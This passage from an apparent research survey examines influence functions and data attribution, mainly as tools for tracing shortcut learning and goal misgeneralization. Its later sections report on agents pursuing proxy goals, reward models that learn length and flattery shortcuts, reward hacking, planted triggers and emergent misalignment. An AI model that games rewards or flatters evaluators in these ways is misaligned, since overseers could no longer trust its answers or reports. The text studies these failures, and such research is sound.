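None of the studies in this section measured the score separately for minority queries or for queries on which a shortcut fails. The Gemma-2B test involved a shift, since the model was trained on instructions and the queries came from MMLU, a set of exam questions, but it did not cover shortcuts. The D3M experiments are closer to what a developer needs, and in them deleting examples by score worked better than deleting them at random. This shows that the scores rank examples usefully, but not that they predict how much a deletion will help.

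### Nine deletions in the ten-example regression

The regression shows how much the sum of the scores can differ from the result of retraining. The table gives the change in the minority prediction from its starting value of 0.156.

| Examples removed | Change predicted by adding scores | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The minority example | −0.385 | −0.707 |
| One majority example | +0.004 | +0.005 |
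| Five majority examples | +0.022 | +0.044 |
| Eight majority examples | +0.036 | +0.178 |
| All nine majority examples | +0.040 | +0.400 |

According to the scores, the minority example has almost ten times as much effect as the nine majority examples together, but the ratio measured by retraining is less than two. A developer who trusted the sum of the nine scores would expect deleting all nine examples to raise the prediction only to 0.196, and might keep them, but retraining without them raises it to 0.556.

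In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) derived a correction for removing k identical examples. For squared error it is exact:

$$\text{actual effect}=\frac{\text{sum of scores}}{1-k\,h}$$

Here h is the leverage of a single example, which is 0.1 for those in the majority. With k = 9 the denominator is 0.1, so the actual effect is ten times the sum. The error grows with every deletion because the first-order formula keeps the original Hessian. The ninth deletion raises the prediction by 0.222, about 45 times as much as the first.

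Exact scores for single examples would not solve the problem. Removing one majority example actually raises the prediction by 0.0049, and nine times that is only 0.044. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this effect amplification. They also describe the opposite effect, cancellation, in which removing either of two examples alone raises the output, but removing both raises it less than removing just one.

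### Groups of examples in real data

Real training sets contain similar examples but few identical ones, so the errors could be smaller. Koh and Ang's team tested this with logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the estimates fail by grouping related examples, such as those with similar features or a strong influence on the same test example.

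The predicted and actual effects of removing these groups had Spearman correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often far off. They were usually too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the loss on the test example, which are the groups a developer would want to delete. A likely reason for this exception is that the loss curve flattens as a prediction improves, so a straight-line estimate exaggerates the benefit. Using the old Hessian has the opposite effect, and either error can be larger.

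Koh and colleagues also studied natural groups in MultiNLI, each made up of the sentence pairs written by one crowdworker. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a group was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. Groups that improved performance on some genres lowered it on others, so a group's usefulness depended on the queries.

These correlations are not guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the influence estimate and the more accurate Newton step had opposite signs. In their analysis of identical copies, the influence estimate most underestimates the effect of removal when few of the remaining examples resemble the removed ones, as happens after deleting most of a majority group.

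Choosing which examples to delete is harder than predicting the effect of deleting a given group. Hu and colleagues looked for the set of k training examples whose removal changes an output the most. They proved that taking the k examples with the highest scores can fail even in linear regression. An adaptive method deletes the highest-scoring example, retrains, recalculates all the scores and repeats. It selected more influential sets than ranking the examples once at every set size they tested, in linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network.

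With 10,000 deletions, however, the adaptive method would need 10,000 rounds of retraining. GSR, the reweighting method of Qiao and colleagues, avoids this computation by refitting only the last layer. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) explains that recalculation can also miss the best set, because each set chosen this way contains all the earlier choices. If the first choice does not belong to the best larger set, the method cannot remove it.

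Hu and colleagues also question the linear datamodeling score itself. This metric adds up individual attribution scores, so a method could do well on it by fitting the assumption of additivity rather than by describing the effects of data more accurately.

### Single examples in deep networks

Unlike logistic regression, deep networks do not have a single best solution. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how well influence functions predict the effect on a deep network of removing one training example. For each network, they chose two test images, one with the highest loss and one with a median loss. They took the 40 training images with the most influence on each, removed them one at a time, and continued training from the finished network for 6% of the original number of updates. The table shows the Spearman correlations between predicted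 and measured effects for networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
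| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The correlations were mostly lower for larger networks, and they also depended on the penalty. On a small dataset of flower measurements, the correlation for a network with one hidden layer was 0.97 when it was trained with the penalty and 0.51 when it was trained without it.

The difference between the two test images is the closest evidence about minority queries. A waterbird in a forest that the network misclassifies as a landbird has a high loss, and the correlation was higher for the high-loss image in nine of the eleven comparisons. This is mildly encouraging, but each correlation comes from one test image, and the image with the highest loss may have a wrong label.

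Basu and colleagues also removed training images with low influence scores, around the 30th percentile, from a tenth of MNIST. These scores correlated much less well with the results of retraining than the scores of the most influential images did. In a dataset like Waterbirds, typical majority images probably have low individual scores too, so those scores may be mostly noise even if the images do a lot of harm together.

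On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. This may be partly because the measured effects were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the finished network for two more passes without removing any data, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68. Removing one image out of 1.2 million probably has a much smaller effect. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the effects of removing groups of images instead.

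Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, reexamined these experiments and considered the reason for the fragility unclear. They first checked influence functions on models that meet the theory's assumptions, then analyzed how researchers validate influence functions. A low correlation can come from a bad estimate, a bad measurement or both.

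### Whether influence functions answer a different question

Some researchers reply that retraining is the wrong standard for influence functions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that a modern network may have no unique set of best parameters, so "the parameters after removing this example" is not well defined. Researchers therefore describe the estimate as an approximation to something else, the proximal Bregman response. This is the change in parameters, starting from the trained values θ₀, that minimizes

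$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}D\big(f_\theta(x_j),f_{\theta_0}(x_j)\big)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in R}\ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

where R is the set of examples to remove. The middle term pushes the network to do worse on them. The first term penalizes changes to the network's outputs on the training data, measured by a distance D that comes from the loss function, and the last term penalizes changes to its parameters. The result describes how this network would change if it had to unlearn the examples while otherwise staying as it is. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that an influence function with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix gives exactly this response once the objective has been linearized.

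The new definition explains what the scores mean, but it does not make them better at predicting the result of retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the original influence function performs poorly in practice, then presents the new definition as a way to avoid unrealistic assumptions. A developer who plans to delete data and train a new network still needs to know how that network will behave.

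The new definition also doesn't remove the errors from adding up scores. In the ten-example regression, the proximal Bregman response equals the result of retraining if λ matches the ridge penalty, but the sum of the scores is still wrong by a factor of ten.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, measured this remaining error by comparing summed scores with the full response. They removed random groups and calculated R², which is 1 when the predicted values are exactly right. Multiplying each sum by a single optimized factor improved the predictions, giving a median R² of 0.891 for a logistic regression that lost 30% of its training data and 0.965 for a ResNet-9 that lost 1%. Dividing each group into two clusters and adjusting each cluster's contribution raised these values to 0.945 and 0.975.

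The clusters also revealed effects that the sum had hidden, such as opposite effects on several digits from the two clusters in one group of MNIST images. Choi and colleagues found that the estimate tended to be worse for groups whose members had more varied scores. But the error is also large for the nine majority examples in the regression, which have identical scores. The single factor accounts for the curvature that disappears with the deleted examples, and in the regression it would give the correct answer, 0.400.

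### When only the final model is available

A developer who downloads a finished model may have its training data but no way to repeat its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that attribution in this situation can measure only how sensitive the model is to an example, not how much the example contributed. As their standard for sensitivity, they train the model further with and without the example, compare the outputs, and average over up to 100 random orders of the data.

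The difference matters for shortcuts. Yang and colleagues found that further training without the planted examples did not remove the shortcut. Judged by further training, the finished network was hardly sensitive to those examples as a group, even though they had caused the shortcut.

Wei and colleagues compared the scores from eight gradient-based methods with the effects of further training. Simple products of gradients, which use no Hessian, matched these effects best at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never matched as closely as the gradient products did at their best. All methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews than on tables of numbers. TRAK with a single network approximated the effects of further training poorly.

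Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, also calculated scores from one finished model but tested them by retraining from scratch. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, they deleted the same-class training images that a method ranked highest, then checked whether a new network still classified the image correctly. TRAK did nearly as well as their own methods, so a single network was enough for it to find deletions that caused errors after retraining.

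But TRAK failed when they planted a shortcut. They added a small pattern to the corner of 500 training images and changed their labels, using a different pattern for each of the ten classes. For a test image with one of the patterns, the 50 training images with the same pattern should rank highest. The table shows what percentage of them ranked in the top 50.

| Method | Planted images found |
|---|---|
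| Random ranking | 1.1 |
| TRAK | 0.9 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 5.8 |
| Similarity of the network's features | 98.5 |
| Best method of Tailor and colleagues | 100.0 |

Redundancy is a likely explanation. If a network can learn the pattern from 49 images, removing the fiftieth has almost no effect, so a method that estimates the effect of removing one image at a time should give it a low score. The best method measures how much more uncertain a prediction becomes when a whole set of examples is missing. Feature similarity isn't designed to predict the result of retraining, but it works here because the pattern strongly affects the network's features.

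### Variation between training runs

Even on the same data, separate training runs give different outputs. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the expected error of a prediction f̂ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better attribution method can reduce the first part. The second part comes from the randomness of training, so no method that uses only the data can predict it.

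This randomness limits the correlation that any method can reach. If the choice of subset and the randomness of training contributed equally to the variance of the output, even perfect predictions of the average output would have a Pearson correlation of only 0.71 with the results of single runs. With the average of five runs per subset, the limit would be 0.91. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, all the methods agreed better with the results of further training when those results were averaged over more runs, and most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 runs.

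MAGIC removes the randomness in training by holding the starting weights and data order constant. This works for explaining why one particular model failed, but a developer who plans to train a replacement usually wants a repair that works for any starting weights and data order. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging MAGIC's scores over several runs would address this, using several times as much compute.

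The same variation affects the final check on any repair. Roder and Schweighofer found a standard deviation of 3.3 points on Waterbirds, so with five runs before a deletion and five after it, the difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points. That is precise enough to confirm D3M's gain of 29 points on Waterbirds, but comparing two similar deletion lists with a standard error of one point would take about 22 runs of each.

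## Goal misgeneralization as a larger form of shortcut learning

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives a wrong label, but a system that acts can make a long series of competent decisions that lead to the wrong result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit colored spheres in a simulated landscape in a hidden order. During training, a bot in the same landscape visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead swapped in a bot that used a wrong order, the agent still steered around the obstacles, but followed the bot and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties.

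The upside-down view took away the agent's ability. With the misleading bot, the agent kept its ability but pursued the goal of following its partner, which had merely coincided with the intended goal in training. This is goal misgeneralization, which Shah and colleagues define by three conditions: in the new situation, the system could still achieve the intended goal, perhaps after a little tuning; its behavior does not fit that goal; and its behavior does fit another one. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

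In goal misgeneralization, the reward is specified correctly, and the unwanted behavior earns little of it once the situation changes. A wrongly specified reward is a different problem because it gives the unwanted behavior a high reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of feedback that made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

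Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the distinction between ability and goal into a calculation. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. For a path ξ that the agent takes, they compare two explanations:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\xi)=\sum_R p(\xi\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\xi)=\sum_d p(\xi\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

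The left side measures how probable the path is if the agent is pursuing some reward R, and the right side measures how probable it is under some fixed rule d for choosing actions. The weights η are prior probabilities. If the reward is low and the left side is larger, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old location and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and behaved randomly elsewhere. The sums become intractable in larger environments, where researchers judge the behavior by eye.

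### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and earns 10 points, the only points available. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

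They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Even at 0%, the agent reached the coin somewhat more often than an agent that could not see it would have by accident, so the coin still had some effect on the agent's behavior.

Minority examples make up 5% of Waterbirds, more than twice this share, and standard training still fails there. This is probably because a network can memorize the 240 minority photographs more easily than levels that a program keeps generating. The required share also depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze and varied the cheese's position within a region in the upper right corner. The agent kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large.

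The CoinRun agent consists of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The two learned different shortcuts. In a comparison of 950 images, the critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through all 114 times it reached the wall. Attribution on such an agent could therefore give different answers depending on whether the query is an action or a value estimate.

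### A language model that asked for the value of 6

Goal misgeneralization does not require reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression contains exactly two unknowns, and in each example the model asks the user for their values and then calculates the answer.

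Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked the user what 6 was before answering 8, although the prompt told it to give the value once all variables were known. The researchers describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering.

The ten examples serve as the training set here, and each fits both the intended goal and the misgeneralized one. No single example is responsible, because deleting any one would leave nine with the same ambiguity. Adding an example without unknowns would provide the counterexample to the misgeneralized goal.

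### The analogy term by term

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives definitions that closely match those for shortcuts. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a set amount C. In one of the paper's games, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze.

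| Waterbirds | Cheese in the corner |
|---|---|
| Core feature: the bird | Intended goal: reach the cheese |
| Shortcut: the background | Proxy goal: reach the corner |
| Majority example: landbird on land | Non-distinguishing level: cheese in the corner |
| Minority example: waterbird on land | Distinguishing level: cheese elsewhere |
| Average accuracy | Average return over the training levels |
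| Worst-group accuracy | Return on distinguishing levels |

Always running to the corner may barely lower the mouse's average return, just as getting every waterbird on land wrong barely lowers a classifier's average accuracy. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. The mouse's average return is then at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that ends within 0.01 of the optimum may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share α of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin ε by which training misses the optimum, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy perfectly. If a share β of the levels in use are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than C on each of them, its average loss in use is more than βC.

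The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. Which policy training finds depends on what is easier to learn, as with simplicity bias in classifiers. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent may also learn a proxy because it can offer more frequent feedback than the intended goal, a reason with no clear counterpart in Waterbirds. In their keys-and-chests game, only opening chests earned reward, but the agent learned to collect keys. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys.

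### Where an agent differs from a classifier

Deleting training examples could not have separated the two goals in the main CoinRun experiment, just as it can't separate a classifier's shortcut from the intended feature when the shortcut matches every label. But a developer with a simulator can separate the goals by moving the coin, which is much easier than finding a photo of an albatross in a forest.

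One level also supplies many training records, and most of them don't help show which goal is right. A mouse heading for the corner may take the same steps as one heading for the cheese until the maze forks. The informative records can also come only late in a level. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and to pick up shields against monsters, in episodes of 25 steps. Monsters were almost always present in those episodes, so shields were nearly always worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

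The larger difference is that an agent's behavior determines its later training data. In another game from the same paper, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. The agent learns continuously, and the game never restarts. At first it chopped so badly that chopping faster always earned more reward. Then it became good enough to cut down nearly everything, and it went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned to leave trees standing. The agent had no experience that could distinguish "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible" until it had acted on the wrong goal. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

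An agent may also learn nothing from a counterexample. In a CoinRun level with the coin in an unusual place, the agent is rewarded only if it touches the coin, and an agent that runs to the end may miss it. By contrast, training a classifier on an image of an albatross in a forest always produces a gradient that favors "waterbird".

This complicates the retraining test, because "training without this episode" can mean keeping the later episodes as logged or letting the changed agent gather new ones. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that attribution has to distinguish these two counterfactuals when the learner shapes its own future data, although they coincide for ordinary datasets.

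Nobody labels the levels either. The reward partly substitutes for labels because a low return shows that something went wrong, but the cause may be an impossible level, much as a high loss can come from a wrong label.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Regret separates these two cases. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the difference between the best possible expected return and the policy's own:

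$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

If walls surround the cheese, the best possible return is 0 and so is the regret. If the cheese is in reach and the mouse runs to the corner, the regret is high. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the distribution of levels Λ that is worst for it:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_\Lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

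Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization for any shift within the available levels. If the policy can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of the optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on its worst distribution, and no more than that on any other, including the one it meets in use. The mouse that always runs to the corner fails this requirement because an adversary can choose a distribution in which the cheese is always elsewhere.

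In practice the adversary is an algorithm that keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret. One version samples new levels from the ordinary training distribution, keeps those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. A more flexible version, ACCEL, also makes random changes to the levels in the collection. This approach resembles Just Train Twice, except that the adversary updates its choice of levels throughout training.

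The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training on randomly sampled levels led to goal misgeneralization until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, every regret-based method generalized correctly at 1%, while ordinary training failed. ACCEL with exact regret values generalized correctly in all three games at every positive share tested.

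Exact values require solving each level with a separate algorithm, which is possible for a small maze but not for most real tasks. The usual estimate is the agent's highest return so far on the level minus its current return. If the agent has never done well on a solvable level, this estimate can't distinguish it from an impossible one. This happened in a game where the agent opened chests with keys. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent rarely did well on them by chance. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

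When no training level distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, ACCEL could succeed only if its random changes could create levels that did. The method also assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels, just as reweighting minority images assumes correct labels. Unlike most of the methods for classifiers, it needs neither group labels nor a guess about the proxy. But it cannot find the episodes responsible for a failure in a finished training run, because it works by changing what the agent trains on next.

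### Attribution within and across training rounds

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, brought attribution to agents that gather their own data. They study proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that works in rounds. The current policy collects a batch of records, the algorithm updates the policy on that batch, and the next round starts with new records. Within a round the data is fixed, so attribution can proceed almost as usual. The score of record i sums over the updates j that used it:

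$$I_i=\sum_j\nabla f(\theta_j)^\top\,\nabla L_i(\theta_j)$$

L_i is the record's contribution to the objective that PPO maximizes, so a positive score means training on the record raised f. The quantity f can be the log-probability of one action in one state or an estimate of how well the policy does overall. The score uses no Hessian.

The most harmful records had inaccurate advantage estimates. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average, and it determines whether training makes the action more or less likely. In a task where the agent had to cross a frozen lake, bad moves sometimes had high positive estimates. These records are more like mislabeled images than images that contain a shortcut. Removing harmful records in every round let the agents match standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Removing all records with negative scores was often worse than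 removing some of them, and Hu and colleagues suspect this is because the records' effects are not additive.

They did not test a misgeneralized goal, and their measure of overall performance would probably miss one because it uses the round's own records as the query. If the coin always lies at the end of the level, records of running right will look helpful because they are helpful in this data. Even if the coin were placed at random in 2% of levels, the average would mostly reflect the other 98%, as it did in the ten-example regression when the queries had the same mix as the training set. The score for a single action is more promising, because a developer could pick a state in which the coin lies to the left and ask which records made running right more likely. But this again requires a query that reveals the failure.

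Scores for one round also ignore everything that happens later. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, followed the effect of a record through subsequent rounds. Let Δ be the change in the parameters that results from giving the record slightly less weight. At update j of a later round t it becomes

$$\Delta_t^{(j)}=A_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(j-1)}+B_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(0)}$$

The first term carries the change through the update itself, much as MAGIC does for ordinary training. The second term is specific to agents, because a policy that starts the round with different parameters collects different records.

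The difference from local scores can be large. Liu and colleagues show that, in a spacecraft-landing game, some records that looked harmful within their own round helped in the long run. Local scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode, which in CoinRun would be the steps next to the wall and the coin.

The predictions are still weak. On two simulated robots, the linear datamodeling score was 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later updates. MAGIC scored far higher on CIFAR-10, but with the randomness of training fixed, whereas Liu and colleagues let the retrained agent collect new records. Leaving out the second term made almost no difference to their scores, but they tested only two consecutive rounds and acknowledge that the term may matter more in other settings. The tree-chopping agent would be worth testing because its own progress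 produced the data that led to its failure.

A fixed log avoids the problem of self-generated data. *D'BEAST* (2026), which studies driving agents, replays such a log exactly and removes either a single update or only the penalty for a recorded event. It also describes work by Deshmukh and colleagues that explains an agent's decisions by retraining it without one cluster of recorded trajectories at a time. This tests the effect of training data on an agent by retraining, but for whole clusters rather than individual trajectories.

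*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) planted a behavior in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model during reinforcement learning and tested, on three random seeds, whether attribution could find the training steps responsible. Ranking the steps by gradient size alone, without reference to the behavior, found the right ones 4.2 to 4.5 times as often as chance. On two of the three seeds, this did at least as well as the best method that targeted the behavior. A study that compared attribution only with random selection would therefore have credited attribution with a result that gradient size explains. One signal that held on all three seeds was the alignment between the gradient of the words that triggered the behavior and a target built from cases where the behavior occurred.

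### Preference labels that favor length and flattery

Many language models learn from a reward model, a network that scores answers and stands in for human judgment. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, with a label for the one that a person preferred. The loss is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where r is the score and σ the logistic function. This is a two-class classification problem, so the influence formula applies without change. Length is a natural shortcut. Pairs in which the better answer is also the longer one are the majority examples, and pairs in which the better answer is shorter are the counterexamples.

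*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model's reliance on length, formatting or flattery as goal misgeneralization, or shortcut learning. "Shortcut learning" is the better term here, because a reward model takes no actions. The language model is then trained on a wrongly specified reward, so the same failure can belong to different categories at different stages of training.

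Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, planted such preferences and tried to find them. They took 15,000 pairs from a public dataset of conversations and flipped the labels of 6.56% of them, about 980, to favor the longer answer. In a separate training set, they flipped 4.17% to favor flattering or overly agreeable answers. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on each set and ranked the pairs by their estimated harm to the model's performance on a special validation set. For length, this set had 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short.

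The measure of success is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair ranks above a randomly chosen unflipped pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on distance or on the reward model's uncertainty. Fifty validation pairs were enough as queries, but using pairs from a different dataset lowered the result to 0.62.

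The method also found labeling problems that nobody had planted. People checked the 100 pairs in the original dataset that it ranked as most harmful to performance on the validation set of short answers, and judged 47 of them mislabeled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100.

The planted pairs have wrong labels that favor a shortcut. A reward model can also learn to prefer length from correctly labeled pairs, if thorough answers are usually both longer and better. The experiment does not test whether influence can find the correctly labeled pairs that contribute most to the shortcut, and reviewers looking for labeling errors would have no reason to flag them. Min and colleagues had to know about length and flattery to build the validation sets. They report that flipping the labels of a few harmful pairs and retraining improved accuracy on those sets, but they did not train a language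 model against the repaired reward model.

Repairing the shortcuts that someone has noticed, however, may just shift the model's reliance to others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model on data that targeted known exploits. The language model trained against it then learned exploits that were mostly different from the old ones. The reward continued to rise while a separate measure of quality rose and then fell.

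### Replacing the output with a direction

A flattering answer is one instance of a behavior that can take many forms, and attribution to a single answer often returns training examples that share its words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the model's output with an internal quantity. When a network processes an input x, one of its layers produces a list of numbers a(x), the activations. A direction v in the space of these lists can correspond to a trait such as flattery, and the product vᵀa(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. Putting this product into the influence formula in place of the output gives

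$$\tau_i(v)=-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x_q)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

A positive score means that training example i strengthens the trait on the query x_q. The gradient still depends on the query. The researchers used the trained model's answers, ranked by how clearly they showed the trait, so this version also needs inputs that bring out the behavior.

They then simplified the formula in stages. Replacing the Hessian and the remaining dependence on the query with identity matrices leaves only the direction and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. A further approximation, called projection difference, compares the activations for the training answer y_i with those for the answer y′_i that the model would have given anyway:

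$$v^\top\big(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y'_i)\big)$$

The vector filter drops the model's own answer and uses only vᵀa(x_i, y_i). Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full formula, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The two faster methods need no query, and Kowal and colleagues note that a developer can apply them before any fine-tuning.

The tests use emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained insecure code, bad medical advice, extreme opinions or faulty arithmetic. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained, and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were. For this trait, the full formula did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. With insecure code, training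 on only the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples raised the rating from about 1% to about 10%. The vector filter worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, where the bad behavior on the test looks nothing like the training examples.

These tests are relevant to shortcuts because they involve retraining under a distribution shift. However, half of the training examples were bad in themselves, unlike the majority images in Waterbirds. A direction for "water" would be strongly active on 95% of the waterbirds, so a vector filter would return the images that contain the shortcut, which would be of little use to a developer. The full formula might do better, because it could rank images by how much they strengthen the network's response to water. Kowal and colleagues did not run it on a dataset with minority groups,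 and a stronger response inside the network would not prove that the label depends on it.

Perfect correlation also makes it hard to tell what a direction in a model's activations represents. A common way to find a direction is to train a linear classifier on the activations. If the coin is always at the end of the level, a classifier trained to detect the coin can succeed by detecting the end. The training data must include levels where the coin and the end are in different places before the direction can be taken to represent the coin.

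In one small experiment, researchers trained a model with 33 million parameters to produce hostile text whenever a certain tag appeared, then compared its internal features with those of the model before this training. The new features ranked the responsible examples highly, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946. The researchers found these features without choosing a trait in advance or using any knowledge of the tag, which is some evidence that attribution can do more than confirm a suspicion. However, the method relied on a clean earlier model and clean comparison data, which a developer would not have if their only dataset contained the shortcut.

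### Whether anyone has traced a misgeneralized goal to its episodes

No published experiment appears to have used attribution to trace a misgeneralized goal to particular training episodes and then confirmed the result by retraining. Langosco and colleagues came close when they compared agents trained with the coin placed randomly in 0% and in 2% of levels, which showed that this category of levels matters as a whole. But they chose the category themselves, already knowing the proxy, and did not test whether some levels in it mattered more than others.

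*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and tries to predict an agent's behavior there from the stages of its training. Even a successful prediction would connect a goal only to a stage of training, not to a single episode.

The nearest case in a deployed product is a stylistic habit of OpenAI's models, which mentioned goblins and similar creatures more and more often starting with GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the company traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal had accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.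 OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* that it removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. The cause was a faulty reward, so this was not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, although the habit spread beyond the setting that had rewarded it. OpenAI also attributed the habit to a signal and a category of text, not to individual episodes.

CoinRun would allow a direct test:

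1. Train agents with the coin in a random place in 2% of the levels, and keep a record of every level.
2. As the query, take states in which the coin lies away from the route to the end, and measure how much more likely the agent is to move toward the coin than toward the end.
3. Rank the training levels by their estimated effect on this quantity, without telling the method which levels had random coins.
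4. Retrain without the highest-ranked levels, letting each agent gather new experience, and repeat this over many random seeds.

Two comparisons would make the result informative. Removing the same number of levels with the largest gradients would show whether attribution adds anything beyond gradient size, which was the problem Nautiyal found. Removing the same number of random-coin levels, regardless of rank, would show whether particular episodes matter or only the number of such levels the agent saw.
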